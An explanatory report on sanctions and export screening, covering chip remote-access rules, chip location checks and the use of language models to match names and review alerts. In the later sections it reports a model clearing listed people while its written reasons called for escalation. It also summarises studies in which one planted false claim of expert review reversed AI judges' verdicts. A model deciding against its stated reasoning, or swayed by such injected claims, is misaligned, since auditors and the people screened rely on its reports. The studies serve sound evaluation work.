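### Remote access to advanced chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent access to one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. Bills to close the gap passed the House of Representatives, but one stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

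BIS narrowed the gap with a November 2026 rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," as a recent executive order directs.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and it applies even if the customer is not on any list.

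"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, added up across all the chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. If each of the 100 servers in the Texas company's order held eight H100s, the total would be about 12.6 million. A Chinese-owned customer would put the data center over the threshold by renting all 100 servers, but not by renting 90.

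Companies can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the work between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total includes "linked data centers," which share resources and workloads over a network. Two linked sites that each provided 7 million units to Chinese-owned customers would together exceed the threshold.

For the Texas company, checking who receives the servers now means checking its customer's customers. Suppose one of them is a start-up in Dubai owned by a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. The start-up's name, address and immediate owner would all look unconnected to China. If the Shenzhen group had instead sold the holding company last year, but a commercial database still listed the group as the parent, the data center might turn away a customer that the rule no longer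 covered.

Identifying a customer's ultimate parent differs from adding up ownership stakes. If companies from China, Japan and Singapore each own a third of a customer, it may not be obvious which, if any, is the ultimate parent. BIS still expects exporters and data centers to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. A Chinese-owned retailer could rent the servers for that purpose without triggering the requirement. Using them to train a general-purpose AI model above the threshold would trigger it. A data center operator may find it hard to tell from the outside which one a customer is doing.

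Data center operators have to keep checking after delivery, because a new customer or a change of ownership can create a license requirement for chips already in use. Operators that served such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19.

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for sales of some chips to China that similarly pass the screening on. The foreign recipient must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, according to the Federal Register. The US government thus relies on an American exporter, which relies on a foreign company to screen people the government and the exporter may never deal with.

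### Checking where a chip is

Customer checks happen mostly before a sale, while location checks could reveal that a chip has moved afterward. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement, according to bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

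The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that three of them were set to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

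The bill leaves the choice of method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. A semiconductor industry group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track the chips.

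One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

Maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km of the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. If it responds in 40 milliseconds, it could be up to 6,000 km away, so it could be in either Singapore or Shenzhen.

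A fast answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is poor evidence that it has moved, because a congested network or an extra security device could also cause the delay. A power failure could also make a data center that follows the rules look suspicious, by stopping all its chips from answering at once.

The method can also miss diversion. A smuggler could move a chip across a nearby border and stay within the permitted distance. If someone copied the secret key that identifies the chip, another machine at the approved site could respond in its place. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's potential effectiveness as high but note that it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It also shows only where the chip is, not who is renting it.

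If diverted chips are rare, most alerts could be false, as in sanctions screening. Avellar and Grunewald propose using the signal as a first check and sending inspectors, or asking for live video, when something looks wrong. A false alert would then take up some of the data center's time. If an alert automatically stopped further deliveries, a network fault could hold up a legitimate business.

### Chips that got past the checks

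Inspectors can be fooled too. According to a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working copies of servers, which stood in for equipment already in China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

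An inspector who read only the serial numbers would have found that they matched the paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines work, examine the labels for tampering and verify the identity of the people present. Inspectors also need a reliable record of what should be on site. BIS's records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but most buyers do not have to keep an inventory for BIS.

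Other reported cases involve ownership. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one buyer that Nvidia treats as a preferred partner and another that changed its name after its Chinese parent went on a US blacklist. Both companies are in California, so selling them chips is not in itself an export, and a check of the shipping address would not flag the sale. A search for the parent's name would also miss the renamed subsidiary. Even the Affiliates Rule might not have covered that subsidiary, because the rule's text refers to "foreign" entities.

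Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to link another major Nvidia customer to past Chinese state investment. This is a reason to ask more questions, but it does not prove that the company diverted chips or that Nvidia broke the law.

Sometimes the rule itself leaves a gap. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department told exporters that companies headquartered in China need a license for the most powerful chips even when they buy through affiliates abroad. Hoodline's *Feds Move To Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026) reported that chips may have been reaching such affiliates for about a year before that. Screening software could have worked correctly and still let those sales through if it applied the rules as the exporter understood them.

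### The Arrow Electronics case

Well-documented cases of wrongly stopped shipments are harder to find. The closest recent example began in October 2025, when BIS added Chinese affiliates of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of electronic components, to the Entity List. BIS linked the affiliates to American parts found in drones that Iran-backed groups had used.

The Affiliates Rule, then in force, would also have restricted any foreign company at least half owned by those affiliates, even if the company had never handled the parts.

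BIS approved the affiliates' return to normal business ten days after Arrow took action, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). Alessandro Bazzoni, the restaurant owner whom OFAC had confused with someone else, waited 71 days.

BIS may have had the right companies despite the quick reversal. The parts may well have passed through them, since a distributor sells to many customers and cannot control what each one does later. Arrow may also have satisfied BIS by changing its procedures. Either way, the government made the decision in question, and an exporter whose software flagged the affiliates in October would have been correct.

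### Getting off the Entity List and waiting for a license

A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change an entry.

Requiring all four departments to agree, rather than three, can make a company's removal much less likely. If each department voted independently and had an 80% chance of supporting removal, at least three would support it about 82% of the time, but all four would do so only 41% of the time. Real departments influence one another, so these figures are not estimates of actual success rates. Still, one department can keep a company on the list. By contrast, removals that the UN Ombudsperson recommends take effect by default.

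Political considerations can also keep companies off the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved more than 100 additions, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. An exporter's software cannot match a company to the list until BIS publishes its listing.

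BIS estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare, five times what OFAC assumes for a delisting petition. When it issued the Affiliates Rule, it expected affiliates to file 35 exclusion requests a year. An affiliate would become restricted without any vote, but to be excluded it would have to ask the committee to change its owner's entry, which requires a unanimous vote of the member departments.

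A company that is not actually 50% owned by listed parties would have a simpler route to being cleared under the rule. If an exporter applied for a license and BIS found the ownership was below 50%, BIS would return the application and note that the sale did not need a license. BIS could also publish the finding for other exporters, which no one does when a bank clears a customer. But the company would need an exporter willing to apply.

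An application can take a while even if it is approved. US regulations generally give the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, but some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions, do not count toward the limit. BIS estimates that filling in the form takes about half an hour. That seems low for an applicant that has to explain how it tried to trace a buyer's owners and why it failed.

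During the wait, the buyer usually still has its money and can look for another supplier. This helps much less with advanced AI chips than with common components, because the few companies that make comparable chips may face the same restrictions.

### How the evidence compares with that for banks

Banks' reports to OFAC give a rough idea of how many payments banks stop, though not how many they stop by mistake. But exporters have no general duty to tell BIS about each order they decline. A buyer may be told only that the product is unavailable, and never learn that the reason was a name match or a missing shareholder record.

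There also appears to be no public test of exporters' software comparable to Latvijas Banka's test of 45 bank screening systems, and no court record of false matches as detailed as the one in the TransUnion case. We therefore cannot say whether exporters stop innocent customers more or less often than banks do.

Evidence of misses is somewhat better, partly because goods leave physical traces. Investigators can find an American component in a drone, or a chip in a country where it should not be, and try to trace it back to the sale. But the known cases are a poor guide to how often diversion happens, because journalists and members of Congress are looking much harder for smuggled AI chips than for machine tools or for ordinary buyers who could not get a quote.

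BIS could improve the evidence without waiting for complaints. If the Affiliates Rule returns, BIS could publish how many license applications it sends back because the buyer turned out not to be restricted. That figure would leave out sales that exporters didn't think were worth an application. To learn about those, BIS or an independent auditor could send exporters invented orders from companies with known owners, some restricted and some not, and record which orders they refused.

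## Language models as matchers and first reviewers

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do two parts of the screening work. As matchers, they compare two records and score how likely it is that both refer to the same party. As first reviewers, they read an alert and decide under a bank's written policy whether to clear or escalate it. In either role, a model can end a case before any person sees it, because a low score produces no alert and cleared alerts usually aren't reviewed again.

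### Scoring whether two records match

The addresses "345 E. Railway Avenue" and "345 W. Railway Street" share most of their characters. A spelling formula counts those characters, while a language model can also use the fact that E and W stand for opposite directions.

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested how much this helps. They took 260 company names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four strings: an exact copy, a variant of the same name or address, a similar string for a different party, and an unrelated one. Eight models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families, each scored all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

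The strongest method without a language model was the weighted ratio, which picks among several formulas for comparing spellings according to the lengths of the strings. Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and detected 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and detected about as many true matches as the larger ones.

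The gain in detection depends heavily on how well the text has been cleaned. On raw text, the models found 40% more matches than the average spelling formula. After Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text and expanded common abbreviations, the advantage fell to about 17%. A bank with poor text cleaning could therefore get much of the benefit from a few dozen replacement rules. Cleaning hardly changed the reduction in false positives, so that reduction is the better argument for using a language model.

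The test left out the hardest names, since it covered no individuals and only ten countries that mostly use the Roman alphabet. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the variants and lookalikes, which Allen and Hatfield then checked in small batches. They kept GPT-4o out of the main comparison, but a variation that one model produces may be easier for another model to recognize than a clerk's mistake or a deliberate disguise. Half of the pairs were true matches, a far higher share than any bank would see.

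### The cost in time and the model cascade

The larger models took about 180 seconds on average to make 400 comparisons. The spelling formulas took about 7 milliseconds, making them roughly 25,000 times faster. A bank that used the larger models to compare each of 1,000,000 payments with just one list entry would need more than five days if it ran the comparisons one after another. It could run many at once, but the cloud service in the test capped the larger models at 200 to 800 requests a minute. Even at 800, a million comparisons would take almost 21 hours.

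Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which methods that need little computation handle the easy cases and a language model handles the rest. The program first checks whether the two strings are identical and, if so, returns 100. Otherwise it calculates the weighted ratio. A result below 45 becomes 0, a result above 98 becomes 100, and anything in between goes to the language model.

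The cascade cut the larger models' average time by 45%, to 99 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. With Mistral Large, the fastest of the larger models, the cascade took 49 seconds. Allen and Hatfield chose the two bounds using their test results, so a bank would have to set its own.

The lower bound needs particular care because the model never receives pairs that score below it. "Mehmood" and "Mahmud," with a plain edit-distance similarity of 57 on this scale, would probably reach the model. A name in Arabic letters shares no characters with its Latin spelling, so the cascade would dismiss the pair unless the program first converted one script into the other.

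### Rules and models on real list records

Smith and colleagues used real records, including those of individuals. Their data contain 755,540 pairs, most of which OpenSanctions' analysts had labeled as the same party or different parties. They ranked the programs by F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × true matches found / (2 × true matches found + false positives + misses)

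OpenSanctions' older rule-based matcher, which gave the two Khalid Mehmoods a score of 0.98, reached 91.3%. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. The table also lists the two kinds of error separately. Its last column is calculated from Smith and colleagues' rounded results.

| Program | F1 | True matches missed | Non-matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
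| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

The models beat the rules only in the last column. All of them missed more true matches than the rules did, some slightly and some considerably, though the rules ran at a very low threshold that also flagged most of the false matches. F1 gives a miss and a false positive equal weight, while sanctions law penalizes only the miss. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher F1 than the rule-based matcher, although it missed about 14 times as many true matches. A bank that chose a model by F1 alone could end up with more violations than before.

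A third of the pairs (33.6%) are matches by construction. They link secondary records, such as two entries for the same person's term in a political office, which the software merges automatically once an analyst has merged the person's main records. With these pairs included, about 77% of the data are true matches, and a program that always answered "match" would score 87.0%. Without them, it would score about 79%. The pairs do not raise every program's score by quite the same amount, although Smith and colleagues say they do. If all the programs got every such pair right, leaving the pairs out would lower the rules' score to about 86% and GPT-4o's to about 98%, so the models' lead may be larger than the published scores suggest.

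Smith and colleagues tested the models on samples, some as small as 800 pairs. Most of the underlying records are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. DeepSeek's model, which a bank can run on its own computers, took about 70 seconds per pair in this test, which is too slow for most payments.

The models missed true matches mainly when a name appeared in different scripts or when the records had a trivial difference, such as birth dates one day apart. The date errors may be partly due to the instructions, which told the models to look for conflicts between the records.

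### When the same name appears in another script

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) examined the script problem more closely by asking small and medium-sized models whether two names referred to the same person. They collected 601 pairs of names, such as a person's birth name and pseudonym, and wrote each pair in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The two names in each pair belonged to the same person.

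When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the pairs of names that belonged to the same person when the names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari. It rejected more than 98% of the pairs that belonged to different people. Many of the names were hard to connect in any script, because a pseudonym may look nothing like a birth name. But the gap also appeared among pairs with very similar Latin spellings, at 32.1% in Latin letters and 10.8% in Devanagari.

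Much of the gap came from a misplaced cut-off inside the model. Before it answers, the model calculates one score for "yes" and another for "no." The "no" score was almost always higher, but usually by less when the names matched. Gopal and colleagues added a constant, chosen on separate pairs, to the "yes" score. This raised the average of the model's accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%.

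A bank can make this correction only if it has access to the model's internal scores, as it does with a model it runs itself, and it would have to repeat the work for each model. Gemma-2-2b, another small model, made the opposite error, accepting 91.8% of the matching Devanagari pairs but also about three-quarters of the non-matching ones. A bank that switched between these models could go from missing most listed people to flagging most innocent customers without changing its policy or threshold.

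### Scores near 0 and 100

The larger models in Allen and Hatfield's test gave most close variants a score of 90 to 100 and most lookalikes a score of 0 to 10. Few scores lay in between, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference. With a spelling formula, the same change avoids some false positives but causes many misses. Allen and Hatfield conclude that a bank could probably choose a very high threshold for a language model without losing many true matches.

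The same pattern makes the remaining errors harder to catch. If a model gives a true match a score of 5, a bank that lowers its threshold from 90 to 50 will still miss it. A bank that uses a spelling formula can look for misses by reviewing the pairs that scored just below the threshold, where close variants of listed names are likely to be.

Suppose a program has rejected 100,000 pairs, of which 10 were true matches. If all 10 are among the 1,000 pairs just below the threshold, a reviewer who checks those 1,000 will find them all. But if the model has given all 100,000 pairs a score near 0, the reviewer can do no better than a random sample, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 10.

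A bank could instead run a second, different program and review the pairs on which the two disagree. In Smith and colleagues' data, the rules missed only 0.6% of true matches, so they would have accepted many of the true matches that a model rejected, and the bank would review those pairs. But it would also have to review a great many of the rules' false positives, which it had bought the model to avoid.

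### Clearing alerts under a written policy

A first reviewer has to apply a policy as well as compare two records. Huyut tested this job with 12,200 invented customers. Of these, 1,200 were versions of people on the UK and EU sanctions lists, with altered spellings and sometimes a small error in the birth date. The other 11,000 were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but not the birth date, some shared the birth date and had a similar-looking surname, and the rest came from a general population.

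A program that compared the spelling of names raised 5,823 alerts. Huyut then added a search based on embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that a program can find similar names even in another script. The two searches together raised 7,383 alerts.

Three models that a bank can run on its own computers reviewed every alert: deepseek-v4.1-flash, qwen3.8-flash-next and gemma-4-31b. Each model received the 291-word policy described earlier, the customer's details and the full list entry. It had to label the name as the same, a variant or different, and the birth date as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict, and then give a decision with a reason.

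Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that applied the policy's date test exactly and escalated everyone whose date did not conflict. These are the results for the 5,823 alerts from the spelling program:

| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated | Per 1,000 customers screened | Listed people cleared, as first counted | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
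| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 206 | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 86 | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| gemma-4-31b | 7 | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models did better with innocent customers because they could judge names, so they could clear someone who shared a listed person's birth date but had a different surname.

### The mistake in the test data

Before the test, Huyut registered a safety standard. A model would pass if there was high statistical confidence that its miss rate was less than 2 percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed.

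Huyut then looked into why the date rule had missed any listed customers. None of them was supposed to have a conflicting birth date, so the rule should have escalated every one who triggered an alert. The misses came from the code that introduced small date errors. It changed one digit of the day, but if the result was 0 or above 28, it used the 18th instead. A person born on the 31st could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a real conflict.

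This affected 21 customers. The date rule followed the policy by clearing them, but the test counted those decisions as misses. The models escalated nearly all of them, and the test counted those escalations as successes even though they went against the policy. With these customers excluded, the rule missed no one who had triggered an alert, and none of the models met the standard. Their miss rates could plausibly have been as much as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points above the rule's.

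Huyut made this correction after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but it weakened the case for the models, and anyone can check the fault in the published code. The fault showed up only because the test included a rule that could not make date errors. A small trial run had already included two of the affected customers and given the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but Huyut had not investigated.

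Whether a miss rate near 2% is acceptable depends partly on how rare listed people are. In the earlier example, a bank had 9 correct alerts and 5,000 false ones per million payments. If Huyut's rates applied there, replacing the date rule with gemma-4-31b would avoid about 880 wrong escalations and add about 0.14 misses. It would avoid roughly 6,300 escalations for each extra miss, compared with about 1,600 for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

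Under the invented costs used earlier, $50 for a wrong hold and $400,000 for a miss, a bank would accept an extra miss only if the model avoided at least 8,000 wrong holds, so it would reject both models. If it also counted a $5,000 loss to the customer for each wrong hold, about 80 would be enough, and it would accept both. Real rates would differ, since Huyut deliberately filled the test with difficult cases and many escalations end before the customer loses anything. But the choice of model could still depend on whether the bank counts its customers' losses.

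### Why the models cleared listed people

The three models failed for different reasons. After the correction, 1,097 listed customers had triggered alerts, and the models cleared these numbers of them:

| Model | Listed people cleared | Labeled the date a conflict | Labeled the name different | Cleared against its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
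| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek's model mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy listed them as exceptions. Smith and colleagues had found the same weakness in other models. Gemma more often labeled a name with a typo or changed word order as a different name.

Qwen's failures are the most troubling for anyone who relies on written explanations. In 17 of its 24 misses, it labeled the name and date in a way that required escalation but cleared the customer anyway, so an auditor who read only the written reason would have found a correct analysis.

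Contradictions between a model's stated reasons and its decisions can account for most of the listed people it lets through, even when they occur in only about 1% of decisions. This makes the models' high averages misleading. The models labeled the birth date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, and their decisions followed their own labels in 98.6% to 100%.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. Ordinary code can compare two dates under the policy without mistakes, so a model doesn't need to. A program can also check whether the decision follows from the two labels and escalate the alert if it doesn't. This check would have caught 17 of Qwen's misses with little extra work. Gemma's mistakes about names are harder to prevent because judging names is what the bank needs the model for. Huyut suggests letting code handle dates and the model handle names, with people reviewing a sample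 of the cleared alerts, but did not test this arrangement.

A reviewer cannot catch a listed person who never triggers an alert. The spelling program missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, more than three times as many as any model later cleared by mistake. It found only 69% of the listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Adding embeddings raised that share to 74% and found 22 more listed people in total, but it also produced 1,560 more alerts. Having people review those alerts would be expensive. With gemma-4-31b as the reviewer, the number of innocent customers escalated stayed at 0.6 per 1,000, so cheap review could make a wider search affordable.

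### Whether a model defers to the tool that raised the alert

A model reviewer might accept another program's alert without checking it. Huyut's models did not accept every alert, since they cleared between 87.5% and 99.6% of the innocent customers who had triggered one. But Huyut gave them no match score or recommendation from the screening program. A bank that adds a label such as "high confidence" to the case file may get different results.

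Two experiments outside sanctions suggest that such labels matter. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. The models could inspect the results themselves, for instance by querying a database. The researchers then added one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This reversed up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts.

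In one example, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then marked the work as failed anyway. For the two Claude models tested, 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern, in which the model investigated, wrote out the right conclusion and then overrode it. These models changed their verdicts more often in the cases where they took more investigative steps. The false claim had the most effect when it came from a supposed expert and used confident wording, and less when it came from another language model.

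In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code, with notes from a program that analyzes code. When a note falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes. When a note falsely stated that a check was missing, the models usually looked for the check and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly.

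Brown and colleagues found the reverse on four of their five sets of tasks, where a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. This may be because Liu and Gao's false alarms named a specific check that the model could look for, while Brown and colleagues' sentence gave only an overall verdict.

A sanctions alert can resemble either. If the list entry includes a birth date, the model can test the claim against it. If the entry contains only a name, the model has little to test the claim against, and the screening program's verdict may carry more weight. Bank files also commonly contain false assurances, such as a note that an analyst cleared a customer last year when the analyst was wrong. American Express, for example, mistakenly put a sanctioned man on its Accept List.

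Telling a model to be skeptical does not reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao tried presenting the tool's assurances as claims to verify, which worked well at first but gave a smaller, statistically insignificant gain on new code. They got better results by using one call to the model to check each claim against the code and a second call to make the decision with the refuted claims clearly marked. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, but another model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

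A simpler option is for a bank to leave the match score and any earlier verdict out of the model's input. The bank could measure the score's effect by giving the model the same alerts with a high score, a low score and no score. If the decisions change, the model is relying on the screening program's score and not only on the evidence.

### What companies have put into use

The most detailed public account of a working system comes from TikTok's payment service. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, a program that compares applicants with people on watchlists. The watchlists cover sanctions and other categories, such as politically exposed persons. Most of ARIA's developers work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, so the paper's figures are the company's own.

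ARIA uses a language model to decide whether the applicant is the listed person and then has it answer a set of questions about its own reasoning. If the model rates its confidence as moderate or low, ARIA can send questions to a human expert. It stores the expert's answer as a rule for later cases and marks older rules that the answer contradicts.

The developers tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases, of which 156 (1.3%) were true matches. That share is much closer to ordinary screening than in Allen and Hatfield's test, where half the cases were true matches. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, with GPT-4o as the underlying model each time.

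| Reviewer | True matches missed, of 156 | Innocent people declared matches, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46 | About 4,050 |
| ARIA with up to 1,000 questions to experts | 17 | About 2,310 |
| ARIA with no limit on questions | 9 | About 1,390 |

Even with 1,000 questions, about 94% of the people whom ARIA declared a match were innocent. He and colleagues state that a match typically prevents the person from opening an account. They do not report how many of these matches a person checked first, so we do not know how many applicants were wrongly turned away.

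The last row also shows how badly self-rated confidence can fail. With no limit, ARIA could ask experts about any case in which its confidence was less than high, and it asked about 3,121, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have been in cases the model was confident about, unless the experts' answers were wrong or ARIA misapplied them.

Human experts score 100% on both measures, presumably because the developers treated the experts' decisions as the correct answers. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often people err. A company would want such a program for its speed, since ARIA took less than half a minute per case and an expert took about 12 minutes.

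Banks also use models to gather evidence for human analysts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). This is the bank's own figure, and it does not measure accuracy.

Research on money-laundering alerts supports leaving the decision to a person. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) argue in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* that a model mainly helps by better supporting the analyst's decision. Their program recommends a decision, cites the evidence for it and lists what missing information would change the recommendation. For a sanctions alert, the analyst could use that list to see that they should obtain a passport number instead of leaving the customer's payment on hold.

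This arrangement works only if the analyst keeps checking. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored employees will overlook the mistakes of models that are usually right. Such an employee might miss errors like those in Huyut's results for Qwen, where the evidence was correct and only the conclusion was wrong.

### What regulators say

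In a September 2022 notice on instant payments, issued before ChatGPT's release, OFAC (2022) wrote that AI tools "may enhance sanctions screening functions and reduce false positives." It encouraged banks to use them where appropriate, based on each bank's own assessment of its risks. Civil liability remains strict, however, so OFAC can still penalize a bank if its model clears a listed person.

Allen and Hatfield's results have no official approval either. They appear in a Federal Reserve staff working paper, which states that its conclusions are the authors' own.

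Some rules limit which models a bank can use. Turkey requires banks to keep their main and backup computer systems in the country and restricts sending personal data abroad. According to Huyut, a Turkish bank that wants to use a language model on customer data therefore needs one it can run itself or through a domestic provider. That rules out many of the strongest models, which their developers offer only through their own or their partners' cloud services.

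In the EU, from July 2027, Article 76(5)'s requirement of "meaningful human intervention" may apply to some decisions a model makes about customers. Huyut points out that this creates a difficulty if clearing an alert counts as such a decision, because the model saves work by clearing most alerts without human review. Huyut recommends that human reviewers check a sample of the cleared alerts, because these include every listed person the model has missed.

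A random sample of cleared alerts would rarely include a listed party. In the earlier example, gemma-4-31b would clear nearly 5,000 alerts per million payments, and only about one in seven batches of that size would contain a listed party. To measure how often the model misses listed parties, the bank would have to add invented listed customers to the queue, as it could do to test its analysts.

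## Whether the lessons carry over to other coercive uses of AI

A bank can test its analysts or a language model with invented customers because it knows which of them are on the sanctions list. It is harder to build a test for deciding whether a family committed fraud or a student is a danger to the country, because there is no agreed set of right answers. This difference largely determines how much sanctions screening can teach about other coercive uses of AI.

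### Why screening might serve as a precedent

Screening has a long history, unlike most proposals for letting AI enforce the law, and it operates on a large scale. American firms send OFAC well over 100,000 reports of blocked and rejected transactions a year. The orders these firms carry out are legally binding, and the people affected never agreed to them. A shopper can avoid a store with bad software, but someone who shares a listed person's name can't avoid screening by switching banks, because every bank checks the same list.

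Screening also suggests whom governments will choose as enforcers. *Decoding Sanctions*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes a choice between relying on thousands of largely unregulated exporters and on a much smaller number of banks that regulators already supervise closely. Regulators chose the banks, and similar reasoning could lead them to cloud providers and AI developers. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips already gives data center operators a reason to investigate who owns their customers.

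The enforcers shape these orders as they apply them. Amicelle and Jacobsen (2016), in *The cross-colonization of finance and security through lists*, studied banks in Britain and India that had to handle hundreds of sanctions, watch and regulatory lists. They argue that banks change what the lists do by adapting them to their own work. The Latvian institution's vendor did this when it reclassified aliases.

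### Where the comparison breaks down

Screening deals with an unusually narrow question that already has a true answer. For example, an identity number can settle whether a customer is the Khalid Mehmood from Lahore. There is no such answer yet to whether a person is likely to commit a crime next year, so the error rate of name matching is almost no help in estimating the error rate of a program that predicts crime.

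Institutions that struggle with the easy question won't always do worse with the hard ones, because a bank may have only a name and a country, while a welfare agency has a file on the person and can write to her. She may also have a right of appeal to a tribunal, which a customer with a frozen payment often lacks.

The harms differ as well. Reviewers at one large American bank cleared most flagged wires in under two minutes, whereas a welfare debt or a canceled visa can disrupt someone's life for years. Treating every brief hold as serious coercion would exaggerate the similarity between sanctions screening and these other uses.

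Defenders of screening can also rightly point out that, unlike a program that scores people for suspicion, the software only looks for targets that officials have chosen. However, its threshold for a match helps determine which unlisted people, whom no official chose, have their money held.

### Lists that copy other lists

De Goede and Sullivan (2016) argue in *The Politics of Security Lists* that the judgment behind the lists is usually scattered. Saying that humans write the lists can therefore mislead, because it suggests an official who weighed the evidence and could explain the decision. The book's examples include terrorism watchlists as well as financial sanctions.

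In 2014, a classified American database of suspected terrorists had 1.1 million entries. It supplied a less secret database of about 680,000 names, which supplied the No-Fly List. Leaked guidance defined "known terrorists" to include people on the UN's al-Qaeda list and an American terrorism sanctions list, although governments could put people on either list merely on suspicion. Officials could then add associates of these "known" terrorists, so they could treat the suspicion behind one listing as a fact that justified others.

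Private companies add their own judgments. The company behind World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, told de Goede and Sullivan in 2010 that only about 10 to 20% of the records came from formal security lists. Its researchers drew the rest from court records and other public sources. The company did not automatically remove people whom the UN had delisted, because it still regarded them as riskier customers.

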